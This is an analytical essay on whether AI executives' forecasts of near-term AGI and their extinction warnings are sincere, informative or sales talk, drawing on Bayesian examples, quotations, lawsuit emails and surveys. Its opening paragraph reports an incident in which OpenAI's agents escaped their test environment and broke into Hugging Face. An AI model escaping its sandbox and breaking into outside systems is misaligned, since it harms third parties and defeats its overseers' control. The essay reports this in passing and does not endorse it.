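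Newport's later position belongs in the top right of the table, where the executive is sincere and wrong. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale* (September 2026), he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had no idea how to build superintelligence. But conversations with people close to the companies had persuaded him that the companies' faith in superintelligence drove much of their irresponsible behaviour. His main example was an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport thought OpenAI had removed the agents' restrictions because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it regarded as a step towards superintelligence.

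He therefore wanted somebody to intervene, though he did not want AI research to stop. His view of the technology was bold to publish that week, because OpenAI had just revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But his case for intervention does not depend on that view, since the reasons to restrain the companies become stronger if he is wrong about superintelligence.

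### What remains of a forecast that is hype

Under premise 2, hype gives no reason for urgency. This could mean that the forecast adds nothing to the reasons people already had for thinking AGI is near, or that they have no such reasons. If the forecast is hype, only the first, weaker claim follows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far new evidence should move a belief, shows why.

Suppose a listener who has heard nothing from any executive thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, which is her prior. She can picture this as 100 equally likely worlds, with AGI near in 30 and far off in 70. Now an executive predicts AGI soon. Suppose he would do this with probability 0.9 if AGI were near, or in 27 of the 30 worlds. He is fairly careful, so he would make the same prediction with probability only 0.2 if AGI were far off, or in 14 of the 70 worlds.

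Having heard the prediction, the listener knows that she is in one of the 41 worlds where he makes it. AGI is near in 27 of them, so her new estimate, the posterior, is 27 out of 41, or about 66%. If he is less careful, only the number of false alarms changes:

| Chance he predicts AGI soon when it is far off | Worlds where he predicts it and it is near | Worlds where he predicts it and it is far off | Her new estimate |
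|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27 | 14 | 27 of 41, about 66% |
| 0.6 | 27 | 42 | 27 of 69, about 39% |
| 0.9 | 27 | 63 | 27 of 90, exactly 30% |

The calculation is shorter with odds. She starts with odds of 30 to 70 and multiplies them by the chance that he would say it if AGI were near, divided by the chance that he would say it if AGI were far off. That ratio is 4.5 for the careful executive, 1.5 for the looser one and 1 in the last row, where her odds stay at 30 to 70.

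The last row represents pure hype. The executive says the same thing whatever the facts are, so his prediction gives the listener no information, and her estimate stays at 30% rather than falling to zero. To go below 30%, she would need reason to think he is *more* likely to promise AGI when it is far off, perhaps because a company whose research has stalled has to work harder to raise money. If he would make the prediction with probability 0.6 when AGI is near and 0.9 when it is far, her estimate falls to 18 worlds out of 81, or about 22%. Sceptics could try to argue that AI companies behave this way, but showing that executives profit from optimism is not enough, because they may profit from it equally whether AGI is near or far.

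A good way to judge a forecaster is to ask what a listener would have concluded if he had made no prediction. If the careful executive in the top row had not predicted AGI, the listener would have been in one of 59 worlds, with AGI near in only three of them, and her estimate would have dropped to about 5%. With the man in the bottom row, her estimate would have been 30% whether or not he predicted AGI.

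This calculation doesn't depend on whether the speaker is sincere. A founder who has been certain for twenty years that AGI is around the corner will say so in nearly all of the 100 worlds, so his forecast is as uninformative as a liar's. A forecast is informative if the speaker would have said something else had the facts been different. Executives do have access to relevant facts, since, as Axios points out, the big companies work with unreleased models for weeks before the public sees them and have early data on later models months in advance. Hassabis shortened his forecast during 2026, which is some sign that such facts affect what he says, unless his reasons to exaggerate were growing at the same time.

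The example also shows how little a long list of quotations may add. If three executives of the looser sort independently predict AGI soon, the listener multiplies her odds by 1.5 three times and reaches about 59%. But these executives read the same results and have similar financial interests, and several of them used to work together. If they would either all make the prediction or all keep quiet, three forecasts provide no more evidence than one, and she stays at 39%.

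All these numbers are invented, and the prior matters most. Someone who starts at 3% and gives the executives' forecasts no weight stays at 3%, and can reasonably attend to other things. Someone who starts at 30% has good reason to want precautions even if every chief executive in the industry is just trying to sell a product. PauseAI's *FAQ* takes a similar line without giving probabilities, urging people to act as though they had very little time. That is a sensible response to a serious possibility, but it doesn't establish how serious this one is. Nor do the executives' forecasts, if they would have made them whether or not AGI was near.

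### Why dates and warnings deserve different discounts

How readily an executive would say something false depends partly on how much it would hurt him. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon does him very little harm with investors, who want to know how soon his product could do the work that employers now pay people to do. AGI in 2028 justifies a much higher share price than AGI in 2045.

Telling people that a product might kill them is an odd way to sell it, and it invites regulation. PauseAI argues that virtually all companies play down the risks of what they sell. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested whether this holds for AI in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024) by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".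 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, said that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Musk was the only serving head of a giant technology firm who had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Lovely reasoned that more executives would warn about extinction if doing so helped sell AI.

Altman's record suggests that executives have the most to lose from giving a warning when they speak to lawmakers. When senators asked him in May 2023 about his old blog post on the threat from superhuman machines, he talked about jobs and the economy, according to PauseAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear.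 If he is right, listeners should assume that executives see more risk than they state publicly.

Other critics think that warnings are good for business. The title of a Fortune commentary by Serazio (2026), *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, sums up the case that a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. Newport's op-ed added that gloomy reports might attract engineers who share the gloom, and cited the investor David Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic was using fear to get regulation that would hold back smaller rivals. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. It adds that even the nuclear energy industry never tried this strategy and always minimised its risks. But that comparison can also suggest that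 frightening the public is bad for business, since the nuclear industry had every opportunity to try it and chose not to.

The reader who commented on the selection of founders had a subtler explanation. Executives want to talk about superintelligence because it makes their companies sound valuable, and once they do, they can hardly avoid discussing its risks. On this account, the warning also makes their timelines more persuasive, because it doesn't sound self-serving.

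Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI's goals in line with people's, supported Coxon in a public post. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. In September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that commentators widely took his post for either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing. Marketing seems less likely. Investors might like to hear that AI is awesomely powerful, but it is hard to see how admitting that the company has no plan for controlling it would attract them.

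So a listener should usually discount a warning less than a date, though the discount should depend on the audience and on how much the speaker concedes. In the example above, the executive says "soon" with probability 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it is not, so hearing it raises the listener's estimate that AGI is near from 30% to 39%. Suppose she also starts at 30% on whether he privately thinks AI could be catastrophic, and that he would say so publicly with probability 0.5 if he thought it and 0.2 if he did not. His warning would raise that estimate to 15/29, or about 52%. He gives the warning less often than the date, and she learns more from it. But she learns only about his opinion, and she still has to judge whether it is any good.

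### From sincerity to recklessness, and from there to control

To call a sincere executive reckless, critics have to show both that he thinks AGI could be catastrophic and that his own work makes the catastrophe more likely. Many executives concede the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. The phrase "for much longer" leaves room to continue for now. Executives dispute that their own work adds to the danger. They say that stopping would make nobody safer if a less careful company took the place of the one that stopped.

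Newport wanted the companies to stop and also to lobby for everyone else to stop. The lobbying is easier to check. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company might have good objections to a particular bill, but it can't easily cite competitive pressure as its reason for opposing a rule that would also bind its competitors.

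Some critics want the authorities to step in whether or not the executives are sincere. Truthdig's 2024 essay *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* imagines a neighbour called Tom, an amateur chemist who says that his next experiment might help to cure cancer or might blow up the apartment building. Tom may be lying or deluded, but the essayist would call the police either way. A driver who tells his passenger that there is a bomb under the car should alarm her whether or not she believes him. The essayist doubts that AGI would kill everyone, so the argument for intervention does not depend on the executives being right. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, also argue that the executives' support for slowing down may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

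"Whether or not you believe me" is a slight exaggeration, because a passenger who knew for certain that the driver was joking would have no reason to get out. But she rarely knows for certain, and when the possible harm is this large, even a small chance that he is serious is worth checking. The analogy is therefore a good argument for inspections, mandatory testing and a duty to report accidents, all of which would show whether there is a bomb. It is a weaker argument for a halt. The Truthdig essayist wants the companies to stop unless they can show at once that their systems are completely safe, which puts the whole burden of proof on them before anyone has investigated. In the story, the police take Tom's equipment away only after searching his apartment.

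## The claim that AGI forecasts are sales talk

People who dismiss AGI forecasts as sales talk make three separate accusations. Some say a near date attracts investment. Others say frightening governments leads to rules that protect the leading companies from competitors, a form of regulatory capture. Still others say talk about future machines distracts the public from harm that AI does today. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all three "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, but he dismisses them too quickly, because each accusation needs different evidence. Investors care mostly about dates and regulators mostly about dangers, so an answer that clears the executives of one charge may not clear them of another.

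### Dates that bring in money

The AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies, made the investment charge at length in 2025. It argued that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over all others. One of its examples was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's climate costs by saying that people aren't set up to solve climate change together anyway. On that reasoning, it makes sense to build more data centers and let AGI solve the problem. AI Now pointed out that earlier promoters of technical fixes at least had to show how their product would work, while those promoting AGI only have to say that it will change everything.

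According to AI Now, the belief that AGI is close also sustains the market. Companies have improved their models largely by using more data and computing power, and only a few can afford much more of either. As long as investors think AGI is close, they keep paying, which strengthens the companies already in the lead. AI Now compared this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on that initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, but the programme failed to meet even its own goals.

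Academics have made the same charge more bluntly. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*, a report for the news agency AFP).

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why investors' enthusiasm has lasted. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. He calls the excitement about AGI "deep hype" because it rests on a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which nobody can check now. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion to pursue AGI, the largest funding round by a private technology start-up to that date, although researchers did not agree on what AGI was.

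Some of the forecasts fit this description well. In October 2024 Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later, which no particular date could prove wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that changes in executives' timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but he offers no data. Testing this would require comparing each forecast with the company's fundraising. Shane Legg of DeepMind, who is on his list, doesn't fit the pattern. In 2011 Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and in January 2025 he gave even odds on "the next 3 years", which meant the same year. His date did not change with funding cycles, though it may always have suited him, since he already had a company to fund in 2011.

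The paper has other weaknesses. Belsunces Gonçalves first describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial and later states that AGI is not feasible, without settling the controversy. He also places the 2023 pause letter six days after Altman's Senate testimony, but it came out almost eight weeks before.

AI Now also cites evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But they were asked about methods, not timing. Hassabis also suspects that an ingredient or two may be missing from current methods, and he still expects AGI in two to three years. AI Now went further and endorsed the view that large models can only remix what people have made. That view now looks wrong, since AI models produced new mathematical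 proofs in 2026.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, gave AFP a kinder explanation for the early dates than sales talk. He cited the selection effect already described, in which people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies. He said governments should plan for AGI even if Altman and Amodei were too optimistic, as they would if there were a chance that aliens would arrive by 2030.

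### Fear that brings favourable rules

Kersting also suggested that executives' warnings could make the public depend on them. He imagined an executive announcing that "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it" and presenting himself as making a noble sacrifice. A government that believed such an executive might license a few trusted companies and shut out everyone else.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made this accusation against Anthropic. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just published an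 essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rejected the charge and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side. Sacks's post was weak evidence of a strategy, because a sincerely afraid man could have written Clark's essay and a state law can hurt start-ups without anyone intending it.

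The accusation spread as the companies' warnings grew louder in September 2026. Vice President JD Vance said the companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). The conservative commentator Mollie Hemingway thought they wanted to control what people could say after Donald Trump left office, and to "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (quoted in LaChance 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*, a post on a conservative legal blog).

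Whether a rule keeps competitors out depends on how it works. A licence that costs millions of dollars protects the companies that can pay for it. A cap on capability, which pause campaigners want, would do nearly the opposite, because the leading company would have to stop at the cap while its rivals caught up. Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering professor, criticised the 2023 pause letter on these grounds in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. He thought it was aimed mainly at OpenAI and gave other companies, many of which employed signatories, time to improve their products. Yet Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported that other critics thought the same letter favoured the incumbents. Critics who infer opposite commercial motives from the same document need other evidence to show which motive is at work.

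Amodei's mid-2026 proposal for mandatory testing of the most powerful models is somewhere between a licence and a cap. Testing would be a heavier burden for a newcomer than for Anthropic, but few start-ups can afford to train models that powerful.

Campaigners and their allies reply that most of the industry has tried to calm people down. In his 2024 essay, Garrison Lovely found only one serving head of a giant technology firm who warned of extinction, and the others he quotes do not sound as if they were trying to frighten regulators. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". Lovely also retells Cade Metz's account, in *Genius Makers*, of a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook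 would do harm with AI.

In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely describes as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Their opposition is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it does much less to defend Anthropic, the company Sacks accused, because Anthropic was not one of the three.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, that the fear of AI is older than the AI companies. Before Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Soares told them that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, not to push for ever larger systems. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei, who did not work in technology then, discussed the risk with Yudkowsky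 and others.

Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. However, he wrongly says that Hinton, one of the experts he cites, had no affiliation with a major AI company, just after mentioning that Hinton quit Google to speak out. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because a salary from Google gave Hinton little reason to warn people about AI.

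The companies, then, did not invent the fear of AI, but a chief executive can hold a fear that others had first and still lobby for the version of a law that suits his company. Evidence of such capture may be found in draft bills and lobbying records, where a company's preferred wording may appear. Someone could also accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the history and still suspect the companies of using the fear selectively. In 2015, when OpenAI needed idealistic researchers, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity. By September 2024, when OpenAI needed customers, he was writing about the future without mentioning extinction. Lovely attributes such changes to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but a cynic could accept that explanation and remain suspicious.

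### The future as a distraction

The third accusation comes mostly from people who study the harm that existing technology does, and it is older than ChatGPT. In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches the history and sociology of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's claims but presents them as threats. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with what the writer Cory Doctorow calls Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray", the overblown claim to investors that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at getting people to buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds helps Zuckerberg make that pitch to investors.

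LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Vinsel's essay on criti-hype in a Twitter post (2023) and said that criti-hype magnified a technology's "imagined dangers".

Five weeks later the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, were furious, and the Mail & Guardian quoted them both. Gebru wrote, "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper." Bender called the letter a "hot mess" that was "just dripping with AI hype". She said the risks had never been about AI being too powerful. She was worried about power in the hands of a few people, systems that reproduce oppression, and damage to the environment, as UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* recounts.

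A third author, Margaret Mitchell, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She thought the letter presented AI in a way that benefited the institute's supporters, including Musk's foundation, a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The authors published a joint statement on 31 March 2023, which Bender lists on her University of Washington page. That August, *AI Causes Real Harm* (2023), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, argued that regulators needed research into real harms rather than what its summary called "glorified press releases about existential risks".

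They were right that the letter used their paper to support a conclusion they rejected. But the letter also included questions about propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, so it did not ignore the present altogether. The idea of criti-hype also has a limit. Someone who warns that a product is dangerous may repeat the seller's claims about what it can do, but is wrong to do so only if those claims are exaggerated. Vinsel's warning is a good reason to test such claims, but critics who use the word to dismiss a danger have assumed, without testing them, that the claims are exaggerated.

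AI Now argued that warnings of extinction, as well as promises, are a distraction. It said such warnings make AI seem all-powerful, encourage people to adopt it and strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems. When newspapers widely reported the companies' own warnings in September 2026, Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, called them a misdirection from something deadlier, the collapse of the American regulators meant to protect the public.

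*AGI Hype* examines how the industry's interests depend on whether AGI arrives and whether lawmakers write rules for AGI or for the narrow AI that companies already sell. The industry does best if lawmakers concentrate on AGI and it never arrives, because companies can then profit from narrow AI under loose rules on copyright, transparency and the concentration of power. It does worst if lawmakers regulate narrow AI and AGI never arrives. If AGI does arrive, the effect on the industry is unclear, according to the paper, but a society with rules only for narrow AI would be caught by surprise. That possibility matters a good deal to the public, and it is a reason to prepare for AGI even if doing so is convenient for the industry.

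Lawmakers can worry about both extinction and present harms. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Lina Khan, who in 2023 put the chance of AI killing everyone at perhaps 15% while chairing the Federal Trade Commission, which deals with present harms to competition and consumers. Sanders's data center bill would require laws on electricity bills and profit sharing as well as on safety. A reader who commented on *AGI Hype* thought that most current harms arise in similar ways to those people fear from AGI, so laws against current harms might help prevent future ones. This doesn't show that newspapers or legislators divide their attention well. But critics who say that extinction has crowded out other subjects need to show that coverage or legislation on those subjects has shrunk. Instead, they mostly describe what the companies would gain if it did.

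### What a motive can show

None of the three accusations can show that an AGI forecast is false, just as an umbrella seller's profit from a forecast of rain doesn't make the forecast wrong. AI Now and Belsunces Gonçalves call AGI a myth or a fiction, and they need evidence about the technology to support that claim, such as the researchers' survey.

A motive can, however, make a forecast worthless as testimony. If someone expects rain only because an umbrella seller predicted it, she loses her reason to expect it when she learns that he predicts rain every morning. The listener who hears pure hype in the earlier example of the 100 worlds is in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares advise studying the technology instead, which is sound advice for people who can follow the arguments. Most legislators can't follow them far, so they have to decide whom to believe, and motives matter a great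 deal to that decision. A campaigner who offers them only an executive's date has given them very little evidence.

Some of the people who offer reassurance also have money at stake. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who compared AI to a microwave oven, sells chips that would be in less demand during a pause. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, and Sacks is an investor. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, sees commercial positioning both in AI companies' calls to slow down and in hardware makers' denials of any danger. A legislator who discounts everyone with money at stake will be left mainly with academics and people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

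Even then, the remaining witnesses may not be independent of one another. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) argues that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He exaggerates, since this hardly describes Hinton, Bengio or most of the 1,580 researchers in the survey. But former employees who learned their forecasts from the same few blogs are no more independent than the executives.

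Some claims that sound like advertising can be checked. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. The announcement closely matched Kersting's "only I can operate it". But Anthropic also gave Mythos to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find and patch holes in their own systems, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Google and Microsoft sell competing AI products and had no reason to flatter Anthropic's. Fortune reported that Bengio, who was not selling a model, said Mythos's capabilities called for urgent international cooperation. The announcement was excellent publicity, but outsiders could test whether it was true, and they have no comparable way to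 test a forecast for 2028.

### Quoting people one does not trust

Campaigners who call AI executives untrustworthy and then quote them can seem to believe whatever suits them, and sometimes they do. A campaigner who says never to believe these executives cannot consistently argue that AGI is two years away because Amodei says so, unless they explain why his forecast should be an exception.

Imagining the opposite forecast can show whether a campaigner is being consistent. If Amodei announced next week that AGI was thirty years off, and she dismissed that as a trick to avoid regulation after accepting "one to two years" as candid, she would not be treating either statement as evidence. The same applies to sceptics who would call a near date sales talk but a distant one honest.

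Two of the uses of quotation described earlier can still work when a campaigner distrusts the executive she is quoting. She can believe an admission that goes against his own interest, and she can object to what his company is trying to build even if AGI is impossible. She can also argue from the executives' own premises. If Amodei thinks that powerful AI may be a year or two away and could go catastrophically wrong, he has little ground for resisting strict rules, whatever she thinks of his forecast. This argument can persuade Amodei and people who trust him, but it won't persuade a senator who thinks the forecast is nonsense.

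Karpf defends a mixed position of this kind. He thinks industry insiders mean what they say, but that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". He is happy for people to use the warnings as another argument for halting data centers, but tells them not to treat insiders as knowledgeable allies. This is consistent with his view that superintelligence is imaginary, because his argument only requires that the insiders believe their own warnings. He worries that people with almost limitless money, each convinced that humanity's fate depends on his own company winning, will do great damage in pursuit of a future that never comes.

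Amodei has asked for a federal power to block releases, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the bill to ban superintelligence, so Karpf is wrong that insiders don't want the government to step in. He makes a stronger point about the companies' promises, which he expects them to drop as soon as they become inconvenient. But someone can distrust a company's promises and still believe what its staff say about its technology. A campaigner can believe Evan Hubinger when he says that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control, disbelieve any assurance that Anthropic would stop in time, and ask for a law for both reasons.

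## Whether the executives believe their forecasts

A campaigner who argues from Amodei's own premises needs him to believe them. His speeches and essays can't prove that he does, since he might say the same things if he were only selling a product. Better evidence comes from what executives said before they had an AI company to finance, what they wrote to each other without expecting the public to read it, and their decisions to give up money or power. But people change their minds, the writer of a private email usually wants something from the recipient, and an apparent sacrifice may benefit the executive in some other way.

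### Before there was a company to finance

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015, when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. ControlAI still quotes the post's warning about superhuman machines. He argued that a machine could wipe people out without hating them. It might only need the resources they use, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm.

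In 2015, Altman was far less sure about when superintelligence would arrive than about its danger. He found it hard to have a strong opinion on whether it was "ten or one hundred years away". In the second part of the post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts*, he called for regulation but guessed that superintelligence was probably still decades off. Ten years later, he wrote that humanity was close to building it. He had therefore warned of the danger before OpenAI was founded, but forecast a near date only afterward.

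AI improved enormously in the ten years over which Altman brought his date forward, and people with nothing to sell moved their dates too. Hinton, who had just left Google, said in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and that he obviously no longer thought so. Altman would have brought his date forward whether or not he was honest, so the change doesn't show that he did it because he needed money.

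Altman was thinking about publicity within months of the post. In June 2015, while planning the new laboratory with Musk, he suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, so that he could release it with a message like "now that we are doing this". He was choosing when to publish a view that he may still have held. According to ControlAI's page of dated quotations, he said in July that AI would "probably, most likely, lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a joke, though it was an odd one to make when he was about to start an AI company.

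Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the 2015 post with Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023. In a note to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they list the concerns he raised there: privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. He did not mention the threat to humanity's existence. They treat the omission as an example of executives being two-faced. It does count against his candour, but it also suggests that he was sincere about the danger, because if he had invented the threat to impress people, he would have had good reason to repeat it at a Senate hearing. He signed the statement on extinction risk the same month, so he had not given up the view.

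Shane Legg is a rare executive who made his forecast before co-founding his company, DeepMind, in 2010. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from December 2009, records that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 and was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He can't have chosen the date to suit DeepMind's investors, though an AGI researcher always has some interest in AGI being possible.

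Legg later described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. His curve peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028, which put the chance of AGI arriving before 2025 at a little more than one in three. When it didn't arrive, a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have moved his even-odds date back to about 2030. Legg kept to 2028 in January 2025, which implied that AI had progressed slightly faster than he had expected.

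He was less precise about danger. When asked in June 2011 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, he said of the year or so after human-level AI, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He seems to have been thinking aloud rather than promoting a message.

### What the founders of OpenAI wrote to one another

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the non-profit mission he had funded. Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* reports that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence before the case reached a jury in spring 2026. Many of the messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on an online forum, and in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's list of trial exhibits.

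The private messages of OpenAI's founders about danger resemble their public statements. Musk said publicly in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In November 2015 he told Altman that he would give OpenAI some of the time he owed SpaceX and Tesla, because if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

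Altman's first proposal to Musk, on 25 May 2015, also starts from the danger of AI. Altman wrote that he had been thinking a lot about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He had no investors to impress at that point, but he did want to impress Musk, who was known to be afraid of AI and of Google, so the email is weaker evidence of what Altman believed than it would otherwise be.

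The 2017 quarrel is harder to explain as a performance. The founders were negotiating a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it at first. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told him that his plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and that they wanted to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They are unlikely to have argued like this about something they thought imaginary, although shares and job titles were also at stake.

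In the same email they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They said they did not understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. Since two people who worked with Altman could not tell what drove him, outsiders probably shouldn't be certain either way.

The archive also contains private forecasts, with dates as early as any the executives gave in public. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though it might not pass 50%. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. He was writing to his own colleagues, and his number was partly meant to hurry them along.

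Sutskever gave a more detailed forecast in an email of July 2017. He expected computing power for AI to grow so fast that in as little as four years there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, given the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take two to four more years of experiments, which puts AGI at about 2023 to 2025 on his fastest schedule. He also thought that people could eventually build it with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI later published that estimate as evidence that it had realised early how much money it would need.

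He also wrote that within three years robotics "should be completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020 AI had done none of the first three. It did prove such theorems, but several years late. Sutskever seems to have meant what he wrote, since he gave reasons and deadlines that his colleagues could check. But he had a motive to sell even in a private email. Its subject line was "The business of building AGI", and in it he asked for thousands more chips and said that success depended on securing funds.

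Musk's lawyers accused OpenAI's leaders of fraud, so a message in which Altman or Brockman admitted that AGI was just a slogan for raising money would have helped their case. No such message appears in The Verge's list, which runs to 1 May 2026. The nearest thing is Brockman's private journal, where he wrote about aspiring to $1 billion and called the non-profit mission "a lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk had cherry-picked snippets that meant something quite different in context. Even on Musk's reading, the entries are about how OpenAI would share the proceeds. Someone can want a billion dollars and also believe that AGI is coming, and that belief would make the billion seem more attainable.

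The jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the for-profit plans and sued too late, so the verdict is little evidence of what anyone believed. The most revealing documents date from 2015 to 2018 and come from people around OpenAI. They don't show whether Amodei privately expects powerful AI in one to two years, or whether Hassabis privately expects AGI in two to three.

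### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of Anthropic's staff to compare their expectations of AI with those of the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

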